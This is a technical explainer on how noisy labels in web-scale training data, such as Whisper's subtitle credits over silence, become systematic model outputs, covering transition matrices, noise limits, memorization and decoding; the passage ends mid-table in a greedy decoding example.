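# How noise in weakly supervised training data becomes systematic unwanted model behavior

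## Weakly supervised corpora and the kinds of error in them

Most large speech, image and text models learn from data that their developers collected from the web. The labels in this data, such as subtitles for audio or captions for images, contain errors, and trained models reproduce some of these errors. Whisper, a speech-recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022, is a well-known case. *The Sound of Silence* (Healy, 2025) quotes a bug report that Whisper always transcribes complete silence as an Arabic line meaning "Translation by Nancy Qunqar". German users get a credit for the broadcaster ZDF. A user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Subtitles created by amara.org, QTSS etc* counted 288 copies of one Italian subtitle credit in a single transcript.

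Whisper produces this phrase every time it transcribes a silent recording, whereas one would expect scattered nonsense from a recognizer that merely worked badly on silence. The usual explanation, which Healy takes from a comment on the bug report, is that Whisper learned partly from subtitled online videos, and subtitlers often sign their work at the end of the file, where the video has only music, applause or silence. If that is right, the model learned to pair silence with subtitlers' credits because its data really contains that pairing. The same data also contains many other errors that leave no such trace in the output, and this difference needs explaining.

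### How developers assemble the data

Supervised learning trains a model on pairs of an input, such as a clip of audio, and a target, which is the output the model should give for that input. *From Weakly Supervised Learning to Biquality Learning* (2020) calls supervision strong when every example has a complete and true label, and weak when labels are inaccurate, inexact (attached to something other than the exact thing to predict) or missing for most examples. *The Weak Supervision Landscape* (2022) uses a broader definition that includes any setting in which the observed label is imperfect. For web-scale models, it is more useful to define weak supervision narrowly, as training on labels that came with the data or that someone made cheaply, and that nobody checked one by one. Label noise is the part of those labels that does not correctly describe the input.

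For speech, a developer gathers recordings that already have subtitles or a transcript, cuts them into short segments, and pairs each segment with the words whose timestamps fall inside it. Radford, Kim and colleagues collected 680,000 hours for Whisper this way (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022), 117,000 of them in 96 languages other than English. OpenAI did not publish that data. Ngo, Deitke and colleagues built an open counterpart (*OLMoASR*, 2025) from 3 million hours of English audio and 17 million transcripts. They used software to identify the language of each recording and its transcript, and dropped every pair in which either was not English. They then used text rules and a comparison with machine transcripts to cut the collection to 1 million hours.

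Image collections rely on alt-text, the text that a web page attaches to an image. The best-known model to learn from such image-text pairs is CLIP, which scores how well an image and a text match. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026), CLIP's developers searched the web for pairs whose text matched one of about 500,000 queries, took at most 20,000 pairs per query, and ended with roughly 400 million. The open collection LAION-5B has 5.85 billion pairs. People write alt-text to describe the picture, but also for other purposes. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) reproduces the alt-text of a concert photograph that names the singer, the festival, the town and the exact date, most of which no one could tell from the image alone.

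Language models train without separate labels. They learn to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it, so a fault in the page is also a fault in the training target. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, describes a corpus drawn from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, from mid-2013 to late 2024. The snapshots held 252.6 billion documents. Rules about length, symbols, repetition and language left 38.7 billion, about 15%, and the length rules alone removed 103.4 billion. Much also depends on how a pipeline extracts text from the page. According to *FLUX* (2026), most large pipelines parse the HTML themselves instead of using the archive's ready-made text files, because parsing gives them more control over what counts as content. The resulting corpora are still enormous. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a model trained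 on 20.7 trillion tokens.

### Six kinds of error

| Kind of error | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned pair | The text belongs to other audio, another image or another moment | Transcripts that Ngo and colleagues found to have nothing to do with the recording |
| Partial transcript | The text covers only some of the speech | A talk whose subtitles leave out the audience's questions |
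| Boilerplate | Stock text recurs across many files or pages | "items in cart" and "read more...", two phrases that the *Olmo 3* pipeline removes |
| Machine-made label | Another model produced the target, mistakes included | A transcript entirely in lower case and without a single comma |
| Toxic or stereotyped text | The text is abusive, or the collection shows people and places in a narrow way | Image collections full of stock photos and Western scenes, as Vo describes them |
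| Damaged text | Extraction broke the text or left code in it | Remnants of HTML in the middle of an article |

These kinds of error overlap. HowTo100M, a collection of about 136 million clips from narrated instructional videos, pairs each clip with automatically transcribed speech. The narration follows the action only loosely, so a clip may be paired with the words "tighten the screw" while the screw is still on the table. Such a pair is misaligned, and its text is also machine-generated.

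Machine-made labels are common. Many transcripts on the web are the output of older speech recognizers, which Radford and colleagues tried to detect by looking for signs such as uniform letter case and missing commas. In the English data of Ngo and colleagues, transcripts written mostly in one case made up 32% of the hours that had passed the language check. Single-case text is a strong sign of machine transcription, though some of these transcripts may have other sources. Developers also make such labels on purpose. A training target produced by another model is called a pseudo-label, and *WorldSpeech* (2026) notes that OpenAI used the second version of Whisper to label audio for the third. It also notes that YODAS, a speech collection in 149 languages, contains machine-generated transcripts.

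Boilerplate and stereotyped text are less clearly errors. A cookie notice accurately records what was on the page, but it is a poor example of writing and appears millions of times. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* reports that advertisements, navigation bars and template text survived the standard filters. Similarly, every caption in a collection may describe its image accurately even though the collection mostly shows one part of the world. Toxic pages are easier to identify, though lists of banned words catch only some of them. The *Olmo 3* developers removed roughly 1% of the pool by discarding pages with such words in their web addresses.

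### From training pairs to output

A model that generates text is a probability distribution over outputs given an input. For one silent clip it might give a probability of 0.7 to an empty transcript and 0.2 to a subtitle credit, and spread the remaining 0.1 over all other strings. It arrives at the probability of a whole text by multiplication, token by token:

p(t₁, …, tₙ | input) = p(t₁ | input) × p(t₂ | t₁, input) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁, input)

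Training compares this distribution with the target using the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the target. The loss is 0.69 for a target with probability 0.5 and 4.6 for a target with probability 0.01. Training then changes the model's parameters to lower the average loss.

Take a group of silent clips that the model cannot tell apart. A share q of them has a subtitle credit as the target, and the rest have an empty transcript. If the model gives the credit a probability of p and the empty transcript 1 − p, the average penalty is

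−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

and it is lowest at p = q. The best the model can do is to reproduce the frequencies in its data. The wrong targets enter the formula in exactly the same way as the right ones.

A decoding method turns the distribution into one output. Greedy decoding takes the most probable next token at every step. Beam search keeps several partial outputs, extends each of them, and retains those with the highest total probability. Sampling draws the next token at random according to its probability. If the credit has a probability of 0.55 and the empty transcript 0.45, sampling will produce the credit in about 55% of attempts, whereas greedy decoding will produce it every time, provided the two texts differ at the first token. So when a bug report says that a model always outputs a credit for silence, it may be that only a bare majority of the silent training examples were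 paired with one.

Speech researchers usually score transcription models by word error rate (WER). They compare the model's output with a correct transcript, count the substituted, inserted and deleted words, and divide by the number of words in the correct transcript. The rate can exceed 100% because insertions count. WER measures some of the errors discussed here poorly. It is undefined for a silent clip, because the correct transcript has no words to divide by. Ten invented words at the end of a 1,000-word transcript add only one percentage point. WER also penalizes harmless differences of style. On several datasets, Radford and colleagues saw it drop by up to half after they standardized spelling and formatting.

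The character error rate is the same calculation with characters in place of words, and it suits languages written without spaces. Developers can use it to grade training labels as well as model output. *Improving Large-Scale Weakly Supervised ASR by Filtering and Selection* (2026) did so for about 90,000 hours of Japanese speech from the web, or 72 million samples. A quarter of the samples had a rate of 2.9% or lower, so their labels were probably almost accurate. The rate measures how much of a label is wrong, but not whether the mistakes resemble one another.

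### Random and patterned noise

Resemblance between errors matters because it can change what a model outputs even when the error rate stays the same. Suppose a corpus has 100 silent clips, 40 with the correct, empty transcript and 60 with a wrong one. If the 60 wrong transcripts are all different, a model that matches the frequencies gives a probability of 0.40 to the empty transcript and 0.01 to each of the others. If we treat a transcript as a single choice, greedy decoding then returns the empty transcript for every clip. But if the 60 wrong transcripts are all the same subtitle credit, the credit has a probability of 0.60, and greedy decoding returns it for every clip.

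Random noise consists of label errors that are spread over many different wrong targets and unrelated to the input. In patterned noise, the errors repeat the same wrong target or occur with a particular kind of input. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) draws a related distinction between three cases, in which the chance of a wrong label may be the same for every example, depend on the true class, or depend on the input as well. Slips of attention belong to the first case, and images that are hard for anyone to classify belong to the last. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains why learning still works under the simplest kind of random noise, in which each of two labels flips with a fixed probability. The noise preserves the expected ranking of the candidate rules, so the rule that is truly best still tends to look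 best on the noisy labels.

An experiment in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) suggests that this three-way scheme is incomplete. The experiment corrupted the labels of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, in two ways at the same rate. When the wrong labels were drawn at random, the classifier still reached an accuracy of 85.35%. When each corrupted label instead moved to the next class in the list, so that the same class always turned into the same other class, accuracy fell to 40.72%. The paper's explanation is that random errors push the model's parameters in many directions and largely cancel, while consistent errors push them in one direction.

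Patterned noise does not always do more damage than random noise. Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, had an image-text model label medical images, then compared classifiers trained on its labels with classifiers trained on labels randomly flipped at the same error rate. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Classifiers trained on the model's labels scored 0.09 to 0.11 lower on tissue slides and 0.08 to 0.20 lower on photographs of skin lesions, but 0.03 to 0.04 higher on chest X-rays with 15 possible findings. On the X-rays, the labeling model often got the disease wrong but still separated normal from abnormal images, and that coarse signal helped with related diseases.

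Real corpora contain both random and patterned errors. Typing mistakes in subtitles are close to random. Subtitle credits are patterned, since the same text recurs as the target and tends to be paired with the silence at the end of a recording. Pseudo-labels tend to be patterned too, because the labeling model makes similar mistakes on similar inputs.

### Why developers accept noisy data

Clean speech datasets, the alternative to weakly supervised ones, are small. Radford and colleagues put a typical academic dataset at around 1,000 hours, and a combination of seven existing ones at 5,140 hours. Models trained on a single clean source also tend to learn its quirks. Speech recognizers trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, can match a human on new LibriSpeech recordings and still make roughly twice as many errors as the human on other datasets. Radford and colleagues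 also cite a vision model that gained 9.2% in accuracy on ImageNet, a large labeled image collection, after extra training on it, but showed no average improvement in classifying the same objects in seven other collections.

Web data is varied enough to reduce this problem. Ngo and colleagues trained Whisper's architecture on their own web corpus and got better results on many test sets than the same approach gave with academic datasets. Their mid-sized model had an average word error rate of 12.8% on short recordings, against 12.4% for the Whisper model of the same size. Results for images are similar. Vo cites ALIGN, which was trained on a very large collection of noisy image and alt-text pairs and rivaled models pretrained on ImageNet's checked labels, but notes that the corpus must be large enough to make up for its noise.

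Radford and colleagues find that variety in the audio helps a model become robust, but variety in the quality of the transcripts does not. Developers want the many accents, microphones and rooms, and they accept the bad labels because the same data contains both.

Whether a learned pattern is unwanted depends on what people use the model for. Models are trained to predict the text that accompanied the input, so if subtitle files often end in a credit, a model that writes a credit over a silent ending is doing what it was trained to do. Early versions of Whisper guessed speakers' names, almost always wrongly, because many transcripts in the training data included them. Those transcripts were correct, and a reader of subtitles may well want the name, but a model usually can't work it out from 30 seconds of audio. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, finds that the text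 Whisper invents comes from a small set of phrases that differs by language, and that many of them are things people really say. "Thank you for watching" is an error over a stretch of music but the correct transcript when a presenter says it, so training the model never to write the phrase would remove the first error and make the model mistranscribe the presenter.

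## When a learner ignores wrong labels and when it learns them

In the example with 100 silent clips, 60 identical subtitle credits outweighed 40 empty transcripts, but 60 different wrong transcripts did not. Research on classification, where a model assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, generalizes this by deriving exact limits on how much noise a learner can tolerate.

### The transition matrix

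Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, describe label errors with a noise transition matrix, T. The entry T_ij is the probability that an example of true class i carries the label j. The diagonal entries are the chances of a correct label, and each row adds up to 1. Here is an invented matrix for animal photographs:

| True class | Labeled "cat" | Labeled "dog" | Labeled "fish" |
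|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Dog | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Fish | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Suppose a blurry photograph shows a cat with probability 0.9 and a dog with probability 0.1. It gets the label "cat" with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56. The same sum gives 0.34 for "dog" and 0.10 for "fish". In general, if p_i is the true probability of class i and q_j is the probability of the label j, then

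q_j = p_1 T_1j + p_2 T_2j + … + p_K T_Kj

or q = pT for short, where K is the number of classes. The training data contains only the recorded labels, so a model trained with log loss learns q. Its best guess is the largest entry of q. For the blurry photograph that is still "cat", although the model's confidence has dropped from 0.9 to 0.56.

If the photograph is more ambiguous, with a probability of 0.52 for cat and 0.48 for dog, the same matrix gives 0.41 for "cat" and 0.49 for "dog", and the best guess flips from cat to dog. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) shows that if every input has one certain true class, the best guess is right exactly when the diagonal entry is the largest in its row. If inputs can be ambiguous, only evenly spread errors leave the best guess unchanged in every case.

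### How much noise the true label survives

Take evenly spread errors first. Let r be the error rate, so that the correct label has a share of 1 − r and each of the K − 1 wrong labels has a share of r/(K − 1). The correct label stays the most frequent as long as

1 − r > r/(K − 1), which rearranges to r < (K − 1)/K.

With two classes the limit is 50%, and with ten classes it is 90%. At an error rate of 89% with ten classes, the correct label still has 11% of the labels and each wrong one has 9.9%. Ambiguous inputs do not change the limit, because even noise turns every p_k into

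q_k = r/(K − 1) + (1 − rK/(K − 1)) p_k

and below the limit the factor in front of p_k is positive. The noise therefore squeezes the probabilities together but keeps their order. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, prove that certain deep networks reach the best possible accuracy up to this limit if they have unlimited data, with no special treatment of the noise. When they trained image classifiers on such labels, accuracy fell only slowly until the error rate came close to 90%.

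If all the errors in a class go to one wrong label, the correct label has a share of 1 − r and the wrong one has r, so the limit is 50%, however many classes there are. Priebe and colleagues confirmed this limit too, by moving labels to the next class in the list. More generally, if the errors spread evenly over m wrong labels, the limit is m/(m + 1), which is 67% for two wrong labels and 80% for four.

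The limits given by these formulas apply to each class and each kind of input separately. Song and colleagues cite estimates that between 8.0% and 38.5% of the labels in real-world datasets are wrong. Those rates are below even the strictest limit, but they are averages over whole datasets, so some classes or kinds of input may still exceed it.

### An early test with massive noise

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) tested how many random labels a network could tolerate. They kept a fixed set of correctly labeled images and added many copies with random labels. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network still reached 91% accuracy with 100 random labels for every clean one. Some random labels are correct by chance, so the correct digit was still slightly more common than any other, with about 11 of every 101 labels compared with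 about 10 for each wrong digit.

They then skewed the noise. This experiment used 20 noisy labels per clean one, or 21 in total. When the 20 are random, two of them fall on each digit, so the correct digit has three labels and each of the nine wrong digits has two. Step by step, the researchers moved wrong labels toward one particular digit until it was as frequent as the correct one. If the shares of the other wrong digits fall in equal steps, the counts work out as follows:

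| Noise | Correct digit | Most frequent wrong digit | Least frequent wrong digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 3 of 21 (14.3%) | 2 of 21 (9.5%) | 2 of 21 (9.5%) |
| Halfway | 3 of 21 (14.3%) | 2.5 of 21 (11.9%) | 1.5 of 21 (7.1%) |
| Fully skewed | 3 of 21 (14.3%) | 3 of 21 (14.3%) | 1 of 21 (4.8%) |

Accuracy stayed close to its level under evenly spread noise until the skew was almost complete. This fits the theory, since the correct digit remained the most common label until the last step. But the result doesn't show what happens when errors concentrate on one digit, because even the fully skewed version spread them over nine. If all 18 wrong labels had gone to one digit, it would have outnumbered the correct one by six to one.

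Rolnick and colleagues also think this robustness arises because random errors cancel out when training averages over a batch of examples. As this explanation predicts, larger batches made the networks more robust. But canceling more noise requires more clean labels. Reaching 90% accuracy took about 2,000 clean labels when there were 10 noisy labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were 50.

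Wrong labels also did the most harm on images that resembled the ones the model was meant to classify. Extra images from a different collection, given random labels, did only about half as much damage as mislabeled images from the original collection, and images of pure static did none.

### Noise that depends on the input

So far we have assumed that the chance of an error depends only on the true class. In web data it also depends on the input. For example, subtitlers' credits often appear over silent endings. Each input x then has its own matrix, T(x), and the limits apply to each matrix separately.

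In a hypothetical training set of 1,000 audio clips, 950 contain speech and 50 are silent. Of the speech clips, 19 have a wrong transcript, each with a different error. Of the silent clips, 30 are labeled with the same subtitle credit and 20 have the correct, empty transcript. That makes 49 wrong labels, or 4.9%. A model that follows the majority in each group will transcribe all 950 speech clips correctly and output the credit for all 50 silent ones. Its accuracy is 95%, and it would be 100% on a test set without silent clips. Doubling the data in the same proportions would not help, because 60 credits would still outnumber 40 empty transcripts.

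Zhu and colleagues turn this into a general result with a quantity that they call relative signal strength. It compares the lead of the true class among the noisy labels with its lead in the clean distribution, and takes the worst case over the rival classes. If the true class is certain and the labels split 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in its favor, the strength is (0.6 − 0.3)/(1 − 0) = 0.3. It is zero wherever a wrong label has the majority. Let ε be the share of inputs whose strength is no higher than some chosen level κ, and let n be the number of training examples. In the worst case, any method that learns only from the noisy labels makes an extra error of at least

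(K − 1)/K × ε + a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/(κ√n).

More data removes the second term, which comes from inputs where the true label leads by a small margin, but does not affect the first term. Zhu and colleagues also show that ordinary training, with no correction for noise, comes close to this bound. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion for two classes.

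CIFAR-10N is a relabeling of the CIFAR-10 photographs by human annotators, and in its worst version 40.21% of the labels are wrong. Zhu and colleagues estimate that ε, the share of images on which the wrong class has the majority, is at most 4%. They trained a simple classifier on these labels, using features from an existing image model, and it classified 95.71% of test images correctly. So human errors on small photographs are mostly scattered, but there is no reason to expect the same of subtitle credits or machine-made transcripts.

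Networks can also learn to recognize superficial signs that a label is unreliable. Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention*, added a smudge to 10% of their training images and randomized the labels of only those images. They gave the network an extra output for declining to answer, and it learned to decline on most of the smudged test images and few others. Because the smudged images had random labels, there was no single wrong answer to learn. If they had all carried the same wrong label, the theory predicts that the network would have learned to give that label to smudged images.

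### Memorization

The limits assume that a model pools the labels of similar inputs and follows the majority. Large networks can instead memorize individual labels, even random ones. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one. Their networks still reproduced essentially all of the training labels, although accuracy on new images was about 10%, the same as guessing. On ImageNet, a network reproduced 95.20% of more than a million random labels. When only some labels were randomized, the networks fit those too, and their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. According to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), it is still an open puzzle why networks that can memorize anything do well on new data.

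Whether a network ignores wrong labels or learns them depends partly on how far training has gone. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) randomized between 20% and 80% of the labels in two image collections. During training, accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fit the training labels, and then declined. The networks first learned patterns that many examples share and only later memorized the exceptions. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, slowed the memorization of random labels while barely hindering learning from real ones.

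This helps only with random noise. A credit that appears over thousands of silent endings is a pattern that many examples share, so a network should learn it early, along with the correct patterns, and stopping training early would not prevent that.

Memorizing labels can also improve accuracy. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) calls a label memorized if the model reproduces it after training on that example but would probably not have predicted it otherwise. Real data has a long tail of rare cases, such as an unusual bird photographed from behind. If the training set contains only one such image, the model can get similar ones right only by memorizing its label. The model can't distinguish a lone example of a small group that will appear again from an outlier that won't, so memorizing both works best. In one example with 50,000 possible cases and 50,000 samples, about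 17% of the samples appear only once, and a learner that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable.

When a mislabeled example is the only one of its kind, a learner can't detect the mistake from the rest of the data, so memorizing the label can still be the best policy as long as labels are usually right. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization research, concludes that mislabeled examples are statistically indistinguishable from useful rare ones during training. A learner that ignores odd labels will therefore also lose some correct ones for a rare accent or a small language. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) adds that memorized rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of their features.

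Feldman notes that memorizing a wrong label is unnecessary and can do harm when many similar examples exist. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), another survey, warns that memorization may also hurt when the noise rate is high, and that it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical datasets.

By Feldman's definition, a model does not memorize a subtitle credit, because it would still learn to predict the credit from the other silent clips that carry it if any one of them were removed. A method that looks for memorized labels would therefore find an occasional typing mistake but miss boilerplate like the credit.

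### More training and larger models

For random noise, the effect of model size depends on whether the model has enough capacity and training time to memorize the labels. Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, trained image classifiers of many sizes on partly randomized labels. As the networks grew, test error fell, rose to a peak and then fell again. More label noise made the peak higher. In the largest networks, moderate noise hardly changed the hidden layers, which encode the features of an image, but it still disturbed the values from which the network computes its answer.

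Zhu and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR images supports the same conclusion. A large network trained end to end on noisy labels got worse as the noise increased. A small classifier on top of fixed features held up well because it had too little capacity to memorize individual labels.

Language models see most of their data only a few times, so they have less chance to memorize it. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on web text to which they had added sequences of random tokens. The loss on clean text rose by 0.2% with 5% random tokens and by only about 1% with 20%. Longer training kept lowering the loss. The rise was small partly because random tokens are easy to tell from real text. A string of them never begins like an English sentence, so learning to continue such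 strings hardly affected how the model continued English. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to the effect of errors that follow ordinary inputs.

Ru and colleagues also tried noise drawn from a narrow range of the vocabulary. The model learned it more easily than fully random tokens, and its loss on clean text was lower when each kind of noise made up 5% of the data. But a simple linear classifier using the model's features averaged only 69.8% accuracy across four text-classification tasks, against 71.2% for a model trained on clean text and 71.3% for one trained with 20% fully random tokens. The gap disappeared with a slightly more powerful classifier (71.1% against 71.0%), so this is only weak evidence that concentrated noise does more lasting damage.

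When most of the labels are wrong, the prediction comes mainly from theory. More training and more parameters bring a model closer to the frequencies in its data, and the credit is the most common label for the silent clips. A larger model may also separate inputs that a smaller one lumps together, which can help or hurt. Suppose credits dominate at silent endings but not at silent pauses in mid-recording. A model that can distinguish the two will stop writing credits in the pauses but will write them more confidently at the end. A model too small to distinguish them might write no credits at all if most of the silent clips in its data were correctly labeled pauses.

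### Correcting the loss, and why it is hard

If the transition matrix T is known, a developer can undo its effect. Natarajan and colleagues proposed a correction for two classes in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), and Patrini and colleagues extended it to deep networks with many classes in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2017). One version multiplies the network's estimate of the true class probabilities, p, by T before comparing it with the recorded label. The loss is lowest when pT matches the noisy label probabilities, and at that point p matches the true ones. Another version uses the inverse of T to reweight the loss so that its average equals the loss on clean labels.

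Suppose annotators label 60% of cats as dogs and never label a dog as a cat. Ordinary training on clear pictures of cats gives "cat" a probability of 0.4 and "dog" 0.6, so the model calls every cat a dog. Loss correction uses the developer's knowledge that only 40% of cats get the right label. To match the data, the model must now give "cat" a probability of 0.4/0.4 = 1, so it classifies the cat pictures correctly even though most of their labels are wrong. Priebe and colleagues point out that the developer must know T, the matrix of labeling probabilities, or estimate it perfectly, and that T must have an inverse. T has no inverse if, for example, cats and dogs get each label with the same probabilities, because the labels then carry no information about which is which.

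T is hard to know. If the developer in the example believes that annotators mislabel 20% of cats instead of the true 60%, the corrected estimate is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and the model rates cat and dog as equally likely. The developer can't tell from the noisy labels alone which figure is right. If 60% of the labels in a group of similar pictures are "dog", the pictures might all show cats, with 60% of them mislabeled, or 60% might really show dogs. Song and colleagues report that methods which learn T as an extra layer of the network generally estimate it badly when the noise rate is high or there is no clean data.

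Even a correct average noise rate is not enough if the noise varies with the input. If annotators mislabel 30% of cats in daylight pictures and 90% in night pictures, with equally many of each, the average is 60%, as before. But only 10% of cats in night pictures are labeled "cat", so the correction gives "cat" a probability of 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, and the model still classifies cats at night as dogs. A separate matrix for every kind of input would solve this, but a developer would already have to know which kinds matter, such as silence in the case of subtitle credits.

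A small set of verified labels can undo much of the damage from systematic label errors. In *Improving Training on Noisy Stuctured Labels*, Abid and Zou (2020) trained a model to mark names in news sentences after extending every name label by exactly three words. This cut the model's score from 0.84 to 0.69, where 1 is perfect. They then trained a small second model on 960 accurately labeled sentences to correct the first one's output, and the score recovered to about 0.80. The second model used neighboring labels as well as each word's own label, which a single matrix applied to each word separately could not do.

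### What changes with open-ended text

Abid and Zou also point out that such labels differ from a single class because their errors cluster and because a label can be partly right. An annotator who misses one part of a car, for example, usually misses all of it. Both are true of transcripts. A transcript may be accurate for ten minutes and then end in a credit, and the transition matrix has no entry for "mostly correct". The matrix would also be impossibly large, with 2.5 billion entries for single tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000 and no practical limit on the number for whole texts.

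A more serious gap is that classification assumes one correct answer, while a sentence usually has many good translations and a photograph many good captions. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) show in *MAP's not dead yet* how much this lowers the limits. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, and a share r of the training targets consists of one repeated bad text. Each good translation has a probability of (1 − r)/20, so the bad text becomes the most probable output once r exceeds 1/21, or 4.8%, compared with 50% for a single wrong label in classification. Yoshida and colleagues use ten bad texts instead of one, which raises the limit to a third. For the abstract of a scientific paper, which they suppose could be written in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, the limit falls to about 8 × 10⁻³⁰.

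The 50% limit roughly holds for a silent clip, which is closer to ordinary classification because its only correct transcript is the empty one. A photograph has many correct captions, so a repeated bad caption could become the most probable text with a far smaller share of the labels.

Yoshida and colleagues then searched several models for their single most probable output. This output was empty for 57.7% of the sentences given to a Chinese-to-English translation model, and for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions given to the 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA. For two versions of LLaMA further trained on complete answers, the rates were 16% and 7.7%, and the empty outputs came mainly from open-ended questions. This fits the explanation that good answers split their probability among many wordings. The study did not trace the empty outputs to empty training targets, so it does not prove that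 noise in the data is the cause.

Ordinary decoding rarely finds the single most probable text. In the earlier example of 20 good translations, the bad text has a probability of 10% and each good one has 4.5%. If 12 of the good ones begin with "The", that word has a probability of 54%, so greedy decoding picks it and never produces the bad text. If all 20 begin with different words, greedy decoding picks the first word of the bad text instead. The outcome depends on how the good answers overlap at each token, which a theory of single labels does not describe.

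Sampling, by contrast, produces the repeated bad text only as often as it appears in the data, but it also reproduces scattered errors. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a collection of 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. The most probable story has no misspellings, but a sampled story has ten on average, and fewer than 3 in 100,000 samples have none.

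## How sequence models turn bad pairs into fluent, repeated output

Speech recognizers and translation models generate their output one token at a time, so they can produce a wrong sentence even when the correct output is by far the most common target in the data.

### Why log loss covers every target

The log loss on a target grows without limit as the target's probability approaches zero, so a model that gave zero probability to a single training target would have an infinite average loss, however well it predicted the others. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, point out that this is harmless when every input has one correct output. When an input has several targets and some are wrong, the model has to give the wrong ones some probability too.

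Take 100 silent clips with the following transcripts. The numbers are invented, though Whisper does write phrases like these.

| Transcript | Clips |
|---|---|
| Empty (correct) | 40 |
| "Thank you." | 20 |
| "Thank you for watching" | 15 |
| "Thank you for your support" | 10 |
| Unrelated lines, all different | 15 |

A model would transcribe silence correctly nearly every time if it gave the empty transcript a probability of 0.99 and divided the remaining 0.01 equally among the 18 wrong texts. Its loss would be 0.01 on each of the 40 clips with an empty transcript and 7.50 on each of the other 60, for an average of 4.50. A model that matches the frequencies in the table has an average loss of 1.89. Training therefore pushes the probability of the empty transcript down from 0.99 to 0.40.

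Rare targets are expensive. The 15 unrelated lines make up 15% of the clips but contribute more than a third of the 1.89. Kang and Hashimoto found a similar imbalance in Gigaword, a dataset that pairs text from news articles with headlines. They read 300 headlines and judged that 35% contained facts missing from the text. One of them announced a Microsoft software release for Thursday, although the text mentioned no day. The average loss was 34.3 on these headlines and 20.5 on the rest, so about a third of the data produced nearly half of the total loss. A model can reduce that loss by learning to add weekdays, and it will then add them to other headlines as well. (Loss truncation, the remedy in the paper's title, drops the targets with the highest loss.)

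Trained models do come close to matching the frequencies in their data. Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, looked for English sentences that occur many times in their English-French training data. One sentence appears 798 times with 36 different translations, and the model's probabilities for these translations closely matched how often each one occurred.

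### What is left when the input carries no information

A model can predict different targets for different inputs only if it can distinguish those inputs. When it can't, its best prediction for each input is the share of each target across the whole group. Recordings of speech differ in ways that predict the words, so the model can give each recording its own distribution. Silent clips don't differ in any way that predicts whether a subtitler wrote a line of thanks, so the best available prediction for each clip is the set of shares in the table above.

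Something similar happens with inputs unlike any in the training data. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained image and text models on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly unusual inputs, such as rotated digits or sketches in place of photographs. As the inputs became more unusual, the predictions drifted toward the best answer a model could give without using the input. For a classifier, that answer is the overall frequency of each label. The researchers attribute the drift to unusual inputs producing a weaker signal inside the network, so the constants that each layer adds determine most of the output. The pattern has exceptions, including images deliberately altered to fool the network.

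Language models usually go through a second stage of training, called fine-tuning, on a smaller dataset. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that a model's predictions on unfamiliar questions move toward the average of the answers to unfamiliar questions in the fine-tuning data, rather than the average of all the answers. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions with the answers A to D. In one training set, the answers were spread evenly over the four letters for questions on familiar subjects, but were always B or C for unfamiliar ones. On new questions, the model favored the correct letter if the subject was familiar. The less familiar the subject, the closer its predictions came to half B and half C.

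They also ran a version with trivia questions in which every unfamiliar training question had the target "I don't know". The model learned to give that answer mostly to unfamiliar questions. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" targets without regard to familiarity, the model gave the answer about equally often to familiar and unfamiliar questions, so the difference came from which questions had those targets.

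Web audio contains plenty of silence, so a speech recognizer trained on it learns which transcripts tend to accompany silent clips. When the input is silent, the model produces text like those transcripts rather than text typical of the whole corpus.

### From an average to one sentence

A decoding method has to turn this average into a single output. Suppose that each of the 15 unrelated lines begins with a different word, and that none begins with "Thank". Greedy decoding then makes these choices for a silent clip:

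| Text so far | Options | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "Thank" 0.45, end of text 0.40, fifteen other words 0.01 each | "Thank" |
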